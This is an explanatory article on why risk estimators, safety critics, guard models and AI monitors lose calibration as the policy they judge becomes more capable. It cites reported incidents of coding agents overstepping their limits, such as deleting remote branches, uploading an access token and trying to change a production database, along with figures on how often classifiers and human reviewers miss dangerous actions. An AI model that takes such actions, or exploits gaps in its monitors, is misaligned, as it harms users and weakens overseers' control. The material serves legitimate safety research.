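# Why risk estimates lose calibration as the policy being judged grows more capable

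## What a risk estimate is and what it means for it to be calibrated

A risk estimate is a stated probability that an artificial agent will cause harm. The risk estimator that produces it may be a neural network, a language model or a person, and it may rate a situation, a single action, a piece of text or an agent as a whole. Developers use risk estimates to decide which actions to block, which to send to a human for review and which systems to release. An estimator is calibrated if harm occurs about as often as it predicts, so that about one in a hundred of the cases it puts at 1% end in harm. But people can collect data on harm only from agents that already exist. Every estimator is therefore based on how past agents behaved, and its calibration can fail when a more capable agent replaces them.

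### Policies, trajectories and harm

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. For a self-driving car, the state is the situation at one moment, including the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the car does next, such as changing its steering angle. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that picks an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that follows when the policy runs. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard notation, in which a policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each action $a$ in state $s$, and the dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state $s'$. A trajectory therefore depends on both the policy and the world. Harm is whatever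 event on the trajectory the estimator is meant to predict, such as a collision.

A software agent fits the same scheme. The state is the user's request, the files and the commands so far, an action is the next command, and a trajectory is a whole session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of harm from the company's internal incident log: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to change a production database. The command alone is often not enough to determine whether harm occurred, since an action like deleting a branch is routine if the user asked for it.

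### Kinds of risk estimator

A safety critic is a network that takes a state and a proposed action and predicts the probability that a given policy will later fail. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained one for simulated robots, whose failures included falling over or dropping an object.

Failure predictors estimate risk over a shorter period. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) built one for a camera-based driving model. They counted a failure when the model's steering or speed differed from a human driver's by more than a set threshold, and trained a second network to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. They trained the two networks on separate data because a driving model makes unusually few errors on its own training set, so a predictor trained on that set would predict too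 few failures. They stated that the difficulty of a scene depends on the driving system, and did not claim that their scores were valid for any other system.

Some classifiers block actions before they take effect. *Trial without Error* (2017) had a person mark catastrophic actions in video games, then trained a "Blocker" to imitate those judgements. In Space Invaders, the Blocker replaced a catastrophic action with the same action with the fire command removed. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code applies the idea to shell commands and other tool calls.

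Harm classifiers for text, or guard models, label a user's request or a model's answer as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines nine guard models that are themselves language models. Each computes its probability from the scores it assigns to the two label words. Language-model monitors review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both while it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice.

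Human reviewers also estimate risk, and in one large test they did it badly. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swapped one of the agent's permission requests for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, so a person's judgement can drift even when the agent doesn't change. Developers guarding their own code might do better, since the testers had nothing of their own at stake, but users of the product approve 97% of the requests they see.

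### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{p}$ for the estimator's number. The estimator is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it gives,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p.$$

The left-hand side is a frequency over some population of cases, and it has no value until someone says which population.

A single case cannot confirm or refute an estimate of 1%, since harm either follows or does not, so calibration has to be tested on groups of cases. Because few cases share exactly the same estimate, analysts sort them into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average estimate in each bin with the observed frequency of harm. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the average estimate. If the estimator is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that harm is more frequent than estimated, and a point below it means that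 harm is less frequent.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the cases, with average estimate $p_k$ and observed frequency $q_k$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k \, |q_k - p_k|.$$

Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10% as poor. The best of their guard models averaged 14.4% on users' requests and 11.4% on models' answers. (Their measure concerns the confidence a classifier attaches to whichever label it chose, which is a slightly different quantity from the probability of harm.)

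*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven faults of the ECE, two of which matter directly for safety. First, an estimator that answers 60% for every case gets a perfect score if 60% of cases are positive. Second, large relative errors in small probabilities barely raise the ECE. An estimate of 0.1% when the true probability is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but it adds less than one percentage point to the ECE. Safety estimates most need to be accurate in this range because catastrophic harms are rare.

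The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of $(\hat{p} - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, and lower is better. It measures more than calibration, as a short derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes clear. Suppose all cases in bin $k$ receive the same estimate $p_k$. A share $q_k$ of them ends in harm and costs $(1 - p_k)^2$ each, while the others cost $p_k^2$ each. The average cost is

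$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

Averaged over all the bins, the first term on the right becomes the reliability, $\sum_k w_k (q_k - p_k)^2$. The second splits in two. If $h$ is the overall frequency of harm, its average equals the uncertainty, $h(1-h)$, less the resolution, $\sum_k w_k (h - q_k)^2$. Hence

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}.$$

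Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution improves the score when an estimator separates cases whose risks differ. Uncertainty depends only on the data, so no estimator can change it. Suppose half of all cases end in harm. An estimator that always gives 50% is calibrated but has zero resolution, and its Brier score is 0.25. If another gives 80% for half the cases and 20% for the rest, and harm occurs at those rates, it is also calibrated, but its resolution is 0.09 and its Brier score is 0.16.

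### Calibration and ranking

Ranking is an estimator's ability to give more dangerous cases higher scores than less dangerous ones, regardless of the exact values. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

An estimator can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated, or be well calibrated but rank them poorly. Dividing a calibrated estimator's outputs by ten leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so the AUC stays the same, but every estimate is now ten times too low. Giving every case the overall average probability makes the estimates perfectly calibrated but removes the ranking, as Malik and colleagues also point out. WildGuard, one of the guard models in Liu and colleagues' study, is close to the first example because its labels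 were mostly right but its probabilities were far off. On requests written to trick a model into misbehaving, it had an F1 score of 92.8% (a measure that combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct) and an ECE of 34.9%.

Medicine offers a longer record, because hospitals often apply a risk model built on one group of patients to another. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* tested variants of one model for this lung disease in different regions. The AUC was 0.79 in the North East of England and 0.80 in London. Calibration-in-the-large, which is zero when the average prediction is right and positive when the predictions are too low, was 0.001 in the North East and 0.455 in London. The North East figure has a wide margin of error, so its closeness to zero is partly luck. The London figure is clearly above zero,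 so the model underestimated risk there even though it ranked patients slightly better. *Validation is not enough*, which followed clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration decayed earlier and further than ranking did. The AUC stayed acceptable for long periods while calibration worsened, so an alarm based on the AUC alone would not have gone off.

Whether risk estimates must be calibrated or only rank actions correctly depends on the decision. A team that can review a hundred of an agent's actions a day will take the hundred with the highest scores, so it needs only the ranking. A rule such as "release the system if the risk is below one in ten thousand" depends on the number itself being accurate.

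### One estimator, three policies

Suppose an estimator gives a risk of 1% to every case in a large group. The group contains two kinds of case that the estimator cannot tell apart: routine ones, with a true risk of 0.5%, and unusual ones, with a true risk of 10.5%. For a weaker policy, 95% of the cases it meets are routine and 5% are unusual. Its average risk is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%, so the estimator is perfectly calibrated for this policy.

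| Policy | Routine to unusual cases | Stated risk | True average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy | 95 to 5 | 1% | 1% |
| Stronger policy | 60 to 40 | 1% | 4.5% |
| Policy that avoids unusual cases | 100 to 0 | 1% | 0.5% |

The estimator and the risk of each individual case are unchanged. If a share $u$ of the cases is unusual, the true average risk is 0.5% + $u$ × 10%, which equals 1% only when $u$ is 5%. **Calibration depends on both the estimator and the distribution of cases**, and the policy partly determines that distribution.

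Greater capability can raise or lower $u$. A weak coding agent may get stuck before it touches a production system, while a stronger one works on production systems every day. A skilled driver, however, keeps enough distance that emergencies rarely arise. The estimate then understates the risk from the stronger coding agent and overstates the risk from the skilled driver.

Checking calibration on the weaker policy would not reveal any of this. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses the term "grouping loss" for the variation in true risk among cases with the same score. In the paper's example, a calibrated classifier gives each patient in a group a 60% chance of cancer, when some are certain to have it and others have a 20% chance. In the two-kinds example, the grouping loss under the weaker policy is 0.0005, about a twentieth of the Brier score, and the calibration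 error is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the loss by splitting cases with equal scores into regions and comparing the outcomes. They found such variation in standard vision and language networks, notably on data unlike the training data.

The usual measures also respond only weakly to a loss of calibration. Under the stronger policy, the ECE is 3.5 percentage points, well within the 10% rule of thumb, even though harm is four and a half times as frequent as stated. The ratio of expected to observed events, one of the simpler measures in Lane's catalogue, is a better guide here. It is 0.22 for the stronger policy and 2 for the policy that avoids unusual cases. Unlike the ECE, it also shows the direction of the error.

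Liu and colleagues' results suggest how large the effect can be with real models. They split one set of answers by the model that wrote them and measured each guard model's calibration on each part. Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. Some of that gap may be noise, since ECE tends to be higher on small samples. The models that wrote the answers also differ in refusal training, not only in capability. So the comparison shows that calibration depends on which model wrote the answers, but not that it worsens as that model becomes more capable.

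Error rates also don't carry over from one set of cases to another. Anthropic reports that one version of its blocking classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. A later version missed 7% of a different set of synthetic attacks, and the company warns against reading that as the rate on real traffic.

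Even with fixed error rates, the probability that a blocked action is dangerous depends on how often the agent attempts dangerous actions. The earlier version let through 17% of dangerous actions and stopped 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, about one block in six is justified if one action in a thousand is dangerous, and about two in three if one in a hundred is. Treating every block as the same probability of harm would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two agents.

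In medical statistics, *Prediction tools for the personalized management of soft-tissue sarcomas of the extremity* states that calibration and ranking both describe how a model performs in a particular group of patients, so neither is an intrinsic property of the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of a model from a specialist hospital whose risk estimates may be invalid for patients at a regional one.

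A risk estimate can lose calibration even if the mix of cases stays the same. According to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in heart surgery, went out of date quickly because patients' outcomes improved. Patients with the same recorded characteristics now did better, so the model overestimated their risk.

### What changes when a policy becomes more capable

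A policy is more capable when it achieves what it is aimed at more reliably, or does so on a wider range of tasks or on longer ones. One way to measure capability is to count successes on tasks of a fixed length. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in 2025. A high score alone doesn't show how harmful a policy is, but it does mean that the policy behaves differently from the ones that supplied the estimator's data. That difference can make its estimates miscalibrated in six ways.

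- The target changes, because the danger of a state depends on what the policy will do next.
- A stronger policy reaches new states, for which the estimator has no data.
- Optimisation selects errors: a search for high reward at low estimated risk tends to settle on cases whose estimate is too low.
- The errors that remain are subtler, and an estimator trained on cruder ones may not recognise them.
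- The overseer has limits, and may be unable to follow the work of an agent more capable than itself.
- Tests may fail to bring out an ability that the model has, so that the estimate describes a weaker policy than the one in use.

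## The same state is less or more dangerous under a different policy

Suppose a car reaches a sharp bend at a given speed, where a poor driver crashes 20% of the time and a good driver 1% of the time. The road, the car and the speed are identical, so even a complete description of the state does not determine the risk. An estimator based on the poor driver's record gives 20%, which is correct for the poor driver and twenty times too high for the good one. More data from the poor driver would not correct the second error. Here the risk of a single case changes with the driver, whereas in the earlier example of one estimator and three policies, each case had a fixed risk and only the mix of cases changed.

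### What a safety critic predicts

A safety critic's output is a prediction about one particular policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this out with a cost $c_t$ at each step $t$. The cost value of a state is the total cost to expect if policy $\pi$ carries on from there:

$$V_C^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots\right].$$

Here $c_0$ is the cost of the first step from $s$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. $Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. If a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, and $\gamma$ is 1, both $V_C^{\pi}(s)$ and $Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ are probabilities of failure. The cost advantage is $A_C^{\pi}(s,a) = Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) - V_C^{\pi}(s)$. Despite the name, a positive cost advantage means that the action is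 more dangerous than what $\pi$ does on average in that state.

A critic network usually takes only the state and the action as inputs, so its output doesn't show which policy it describes. The estimate still depends on the policy, because developers train the critic to match the cost of the current step plus its own estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there. With a new policy, the correct estimate changes even in states that are common in the training data.

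The same is true of language models that reason in steps. A process reward model scores an unfinished solution, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) interprets the score as the probability that a given language model will reach a correct answer if it continues. The choice of model matters because a strong model may finish a half-written proof that a weaker one cannot. The paper reports that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, and so underestimate the chance of failure. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) describe the same overestimation in *Distributional Process Reward Models*. Their correction maps the scores to a range of success probabilities, and it substantially improved calibration for reward models whose ranking was reliable.

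### How total risk changes with the policy

Suppose the road has two such bends, and at each one the driver brakes either early or late. Braking early leads to a crash 1% of the time, and braking late 39% of the time. The poor driver brakes early half the time, which gives the 20% chance of a crash per bend, and the good driver always brakes early. Over the whole road, the poor driver's chance of crashing is 1 − 0.8² = 36%, and the good driver's is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

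A perfect critic for the poor driver estimates the risk of braking early at the first bend as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 20.8%, because the poor driver still has to get round the second bend. For the good driver, the same action in the same state carries a risk of 1.99%. So the critic overestimates the good driver's risk even for an action that both drivers take.

An exact formula connects the two totals. Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ from the start of an episode, and let a new policy $\pi'$ replace $\pi$. In expectation, the old policy's cost advantage at step $t$ is

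$$A_C^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + \gamma V_C^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V_C^{\pi}(s_t).$$

Now let the new policy run, multiply each step's advantage by $\gamma^t$ and add them all up. The value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. Only the value of the first state remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_C^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V_C^{\pi}(s_0)\right] = J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi).$$

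The last step holds because both policies start from the same states. To rewrite the sum as an average over states, let $d^{\pi'}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi')$ be the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state $s$, and let $\bar{A}(s)$ be the average of $A_C^{\pi}(s,a)$ over the actions that the new policy takes there. Then

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\,\bar{A}(s).$$

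This is the performance difference identity, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit to earlier work by Kakade and Langford.

We can check this on the two bends, using the version that adds up the steps because $\gamma$ is 1. At the first bend, the advantage of braking early is 20.8% − 36%, or −15.2 percentage points. At the second, which the good driver reaches 99% of the time, it is 1% − 20%, or −19 points. The total is −15.2 − 0.99 × 19 = −34.0 points, which matches the drop from 36% to 1.99%.

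The old policy's critic is enough to calculate the new policy's total risk if we know which states the new policy visits. But *ACPO* (2023), a paper on training under cost limits, points out that the new policy's trajectories are not available until the policy has changed.

### Using the old policy's states instead

The obvious shortcut, averaging over the states that the old policy visited, overestimates the good driver's risk. The poor driver reaches the second bend only 80% of the time, so the sum becomes −15.2 − 0.8 × 19 = −30.4 percentage points. This lowers the forecast from 36% to 5.6%, which is still nearly three times the true risk of 1.99%.

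Achiam and colleagues proved how large the error of this shortcut can be. For any two policies,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\,\bar{A}(s) + \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

The states now come from the old policy, but this adds a penalty that grows with $D$, the average total variation distance between the policies in those states. In a single state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of the new policy's actions.

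The penalty comes from replacing one set of states with the other, which changes the average advantage by at most $\epsilon$ times the total difference between the two state distributions. That difference is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the policies, because a single different action can put the agent on a different path for the rest of the episode.

For long tasks the penalty soon becomes enormous. Let $\gamma$ be 0.99, $\epsilon$ 0.05 and the average distance 0.1, so that the two policies could agree on nine actions in ten. The penalty is then

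$$\frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 0.1}{(1-0.99)^2} = 99.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless the other terms add up to less than 1. For the penalty to fall to 1, the policies could differ on only about one action in a thousand. But with $\gamma$ at 0.9, the original distance of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.9 against a maximum total cost of 10.

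This loose bound covers the worst case, in which every deviation leads to a dangerous state. The two drivers show that the real error can be modest, so the bound doesn't show that the old estimates are wrong. But a small average difference between policies doesn't guarantee similar risk over a long task. Achiam and colleagues used the result to train policies in small steps. They found that the penalty would make those steps too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1, so they put a fixed limit on the size of each step instead.

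### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

Risk estimates from weaker agents can still be useful when they are too high or too low. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) looks at how to test agents that rarely fail. For example, a car company that needs a crash rate below one in 100 million miles would have to drive at least that far to show it. The paper's method needs less testing because it uses the failures of earlier versions of an agent to learn where the latest version is likely to fail.

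They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from a starting condition $x$ and a description $\theta$ of the agent. The description included how far training had progressed and, where it applied, how much random noise the agent added to its actions. They used data from past training episodes but left out the beginning of training, when the agents failed very often.

In the driving test, the agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The starting condition was the shape of the track, defined by twelve numbers. In the humanoid test, a simulated human body started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell. The humanoid agent trained for about 300,000 episodes and afterwards failed about once in 110,000 episodes (the median of five agents). A predictor trained only on the finished agent would have had almost no failures to learn from.

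To find a failure, the team drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. In a second experiment, they estimated the overall failure rate and counted the episodes needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
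|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198-fold |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the risk, driving | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14-fold |
| Estimate the risk, humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. On the humanoid, the search took about 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

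The team also replayed the exact starting conditions that had led to failures in training. On the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, and for one agent none of the replayed poses caused one. An agent can learn to handle the poses it fell from and still have the underlying weakness. The predictor did better because it generalised from those poses to similar ones.

### Why the ranking carries over and the level does not

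Uesato and colleagues explain the result with a simplified case in which the failure probability is a product,

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here $g$ measures how difficult the starting condition is and $h$ how prone the agent is to fail. Suppose 90% of poses are stable and 10% are awkward, and awkward poses are a hundred times as dangerous for every agent. A weaker agent falls from 0.01% of stable poses and 1% of awkward ones. A stronger agent falls a hundred times less often, so its rates are 0.0001% and 0.01%. A predictor based on the weaker agent ranks the poses correctly for the stronger one, but every probability it gives is a hundred times too high.

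If learning $g$ takes a fixed number of failures, the weaker agent produces them a hundred times faster. The value of $h$ for the stronger agent is still hard to learn because that agent hardly ever fails. But the search for failures doesn't need $h$, since multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't change which one is highest.

Estimating the overall risk does require the right level, and importance sampling supplies it. The tester runs the new agent on risky starting conditions more often than they would normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If a starting condition has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimate from $n$ episodes is

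$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ ended in failure and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues proved that this estimate varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, with $f$ the true failure probability. They used the predictor's output in its place.

In the example, the predictions for the two kinds of pose differ by a factor of 100, so awkward poses get ten times their usual weight relative to stable ones and make up 53% of the test instead of 10%. A fall from an awkward pose then counts as 0.19 of a fall, and a fall from a stable pose counts as 1.9 falls. On average the estimate equals the stronger agent's true failure rate, about one in 92,000. The hundredfold error in the predictions cancels because the test probabilities must add up to one.

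The calibration therefore comes from new tests on the stronger agent, which took 15,000 episodes for the humanoid. Data from the weaker agents only make those tests more efficient.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the agents in the training data failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent fails in very different ways, the predictor may give some dangerous starting conditions wrongly low predictions. The test will then rarely include them, and a limited number of episodes will often give too low a failure rate. The researchers suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. In both of their experiments, the weaker and stronger agents were versions of one agent learning one task, so related failures were likely. Related failures are less likely when the stronger agent is a different system that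 solves the task in another way.

### When the old estimate is too high and when it is too low

Uesato and colleagues remark that a predictor trained on weaker agents typically overestimates the failure probability. By the performance difference identity, if the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of zero or less in every state, its total cost is no higher than the old policy's from any starting point. The old critic's estimates are then either correct or too high everywhere.

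Accidents often meet this condition, at least roughly. A crash ends the drive and a fall ends the episode, so an agent that gets better at collecting reward also gets better at avoiding crashes and falls. A blocker that still uses the old, too-high risk estimates will stop a skilled agent from doing things it could do safely.

More training doesn't always bring fewer accidents. Uesato and colleagues measured the failure rates of 50 versions of the humanoid agent from successive points in training, and found that reliability rose and fell. Failures had become so rare that they had little effect on training. A tester who assumed that the last version had the lowest risk could therefore have been wrong.

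The old estimate can also be too low when the harmful behaviour earns reward. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle, with a limit on how much it could leave a narrower safe zone. One of the training methods they compared gradually adjusts the penalty for leaving the zone. Under that method, the robot roughly respected the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then its violations rose sharply. An estimate made before the robot could run would have been far too low afterwards. Whether the old estimate is too high or too low therefore depends on whether the new skill helps the agent avoid the harm or makes the harm easier to cause.

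### Critics that train alongside the policy

Many systems retrain the critic as the policy improves to keep it from becoming outdated, but a better policy produces fewer failures to train on. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within a set number of steps. They warn that as falls become rare, the training data shift towards safe cases and the critic loses what it had learned about earlier kinds of failure. To prevent this, they store unsafe cases separately and include a fixed share of them in every round of training.

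Storing old failures tends to make the risk estimate too high, for two reasons. A stored case records that an earlier policy fell, when the current one might have recovered. A fixed share of failures also tends to push the predicted probabilities above the real frequency, unless someone corrects for it. In tests by Ju and colleagues on unfamiliar terrain with strong pushes, predicting 25 steps ahead worked better than predicting 50 ahead, which tended to make the critic overcautious. They attribute this to harder training and overfitting. A shorter prediction also depends on fewer of the policy's later choices.

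In other systems the critic's estimates are too low even for the policy it trains with. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two standard training methods, one of them Constrained Policy Optimization. They compared the critics' estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy and found that the estimates were consistently and significantly too low. They attribute this to training favouring actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose estimate is low only by mistake.

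To correct this, Gao and colleagues stored recently visited unsafe states and raised the estimated cost of similar ones. This brought the estimates close to the true values, and the agents broke their cost limits less often. Adding the same constant to every estimate worked less well because it reduced the agents' reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The stored states come from the previous policy, so the method also limits how much each update can change the policy.

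Other researchers deliberately make the critic overestimate cost. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that an error in the level of an estimate matters more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, but an underestimate of cost can make an unsafe policy appear to be within its limit. Its method uses the average of several critics' estimates plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which also rules out some safe policies.

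*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic, the model that estimates the probability of failure, to lean towards overestimating risk. Besides fitting the observed failures, the training objective raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. Before the agent acts, the system redraws any action whose estimate is above a threshold. If 100 draws produce no acceptable action, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate. In simulated navigation, object-pushing and walking tasks, this reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures still occurred when the permitted failure probability was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

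Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure probability of the policy after each update. With high probability it is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. The third term is the penalty from Achiam and colleagues' bound, with $\epsilon_C$ in place of $\epsilon$. The number $\delta$ limits the size of the update, as measured by a different distance between policies. A large enough overestimate cancels the penalty and keeps the new policy's failure probability within $\chi$.

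The bound covers one small update, from a policy to its immediate successor. It doesn't apply to a critic that developers freeze and later use on a much stronger policy. Even for a single update, the bound can require a $\Delta$ that is impossibly large. Since $\epsilon_C$ depends on the new policy, the team can only assume its largest possible value, 2. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\delta$ at 0.01, $\Delta$ would then have to exceed 28, but the critic's output cannot go above 1. For a $\Delta$ of 1 to be enough, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00001.

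Caution can also reduce performance. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue in *COP-Q* that separate cautious estimates for reward and safety can produce a policy that is safe but achieves little. Merging the two into one score before allowing for uncertainty can instead overestimate safety. Their method keeps the safety estimate cautious and makes the reward estimate less cautious, depending on how the errors in the two are correlated.

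A different approach is to estimate risk under a policy that doesn't change. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first train a safety policy whose only task is to keep a simulated drone or balancing cart safe, and then freeze it together with its critics. A second policy learns to reach goals. Before each action it takes, the critics estimate whether the safety policy could still recover afterwards, and the safety policy takes over if that is doubtful. The estimate doesn't become outdated as the goal-seeking policy improves, because it depends on that policy only through its next action. But it doesn't measure the risk of letting the goal-seeking policy run alone, and it is useful only while the safety policy can take control.

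## Stronger policies reach states the estimator has not seen

The performance difference identity averages over the states that the new policy visits, and a more capable policy often visits states that the old one rarely reached. The estimator must then estimate risk in states for which it has little or no data, even if the risk of every state stays fixed.

### Small gains in reliability lead to new states

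In some tasks, each step depends on the one before, so a single mistake ends the run. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For example, $p$ might be 0.9 for a weaker agent and 0.99 for a stronger one.

| Steps completed | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% of runs | 90% of runs | 2.6 |
| 30 | 4.2% | 74% | 17 |
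| 100 | 0.0027% | 37% | 13,800 |

Of the 1,000 runs of the weaker agent used to train the estimator, about 42 got past step 30. The stronger agent gets that far in about 740 of 1,000 runs, so most of what happens after step 30 is missing from the estimator's training data. This matters most if the dangerous actions come late, as when a coding agent touches the production system only at the end of a task.

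Real agents can recover from mistakes, and some steps are harder than others, but their results follow a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on a 32-step range, while the next best model completed 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Until then, AISI had no data on how a model behaves near the end of that second range.

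The state distribution can change even when the model stays the same. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), so the model gets further when its user pays for a longer run.

### Covariate shift and the density ratio

Let $x$ be everything the estimator receives about a case, such as a state and a proposed action. Covariate shift means the distribution of $x$ changes, from $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ to $p_{\text{new}}(x)$, while the probability of harm given $x$ stays the same. In the example of the two drivers, by contrast, the bend stayed the same and its risk changed.

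In practice both changes tend to happen together. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates them for process reward models. Let $r(c)$ be the score of an unfinished solution $c$, let $q^{\pi_1}(c)$ be the true chance of success under the policy that supplied the training data, and let $q^{\pi_2}(c)$ be the chance under the policy now in use. Then

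$$r(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c) = \left[r(c) - q^{\pi_1}(c)\right] + \left[q^{\pi_1}(c) - q^{\pi_2}(c)\right].$$

The first bracket is the estimator's error for the policy it learned from, which can grow on unfamiliar cases. The second is the change of target. To isolate the first, the researchers kept the policy the same and compared familiar problems with unfamiliar ones, using a reward model built on InternVL3-8B, a model that handles images and text. The reward model overestimated the chance of success more on the unfamiliar problems, so unfamiliarity alone was enough to make the estimate worse.

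Covariate shift does not harm an estimator that is exactly right for every $x$, but trained networks are usually right only on average over a group, as with the routine and unusual cases earlier. They fit closely where the data are dense and loosely elsewhere.

If we know how the mix has changed, we can correct for it. The density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

is the number of times more often the new policy meets case $x$. For any quantity $f(x)$, such as the risk,

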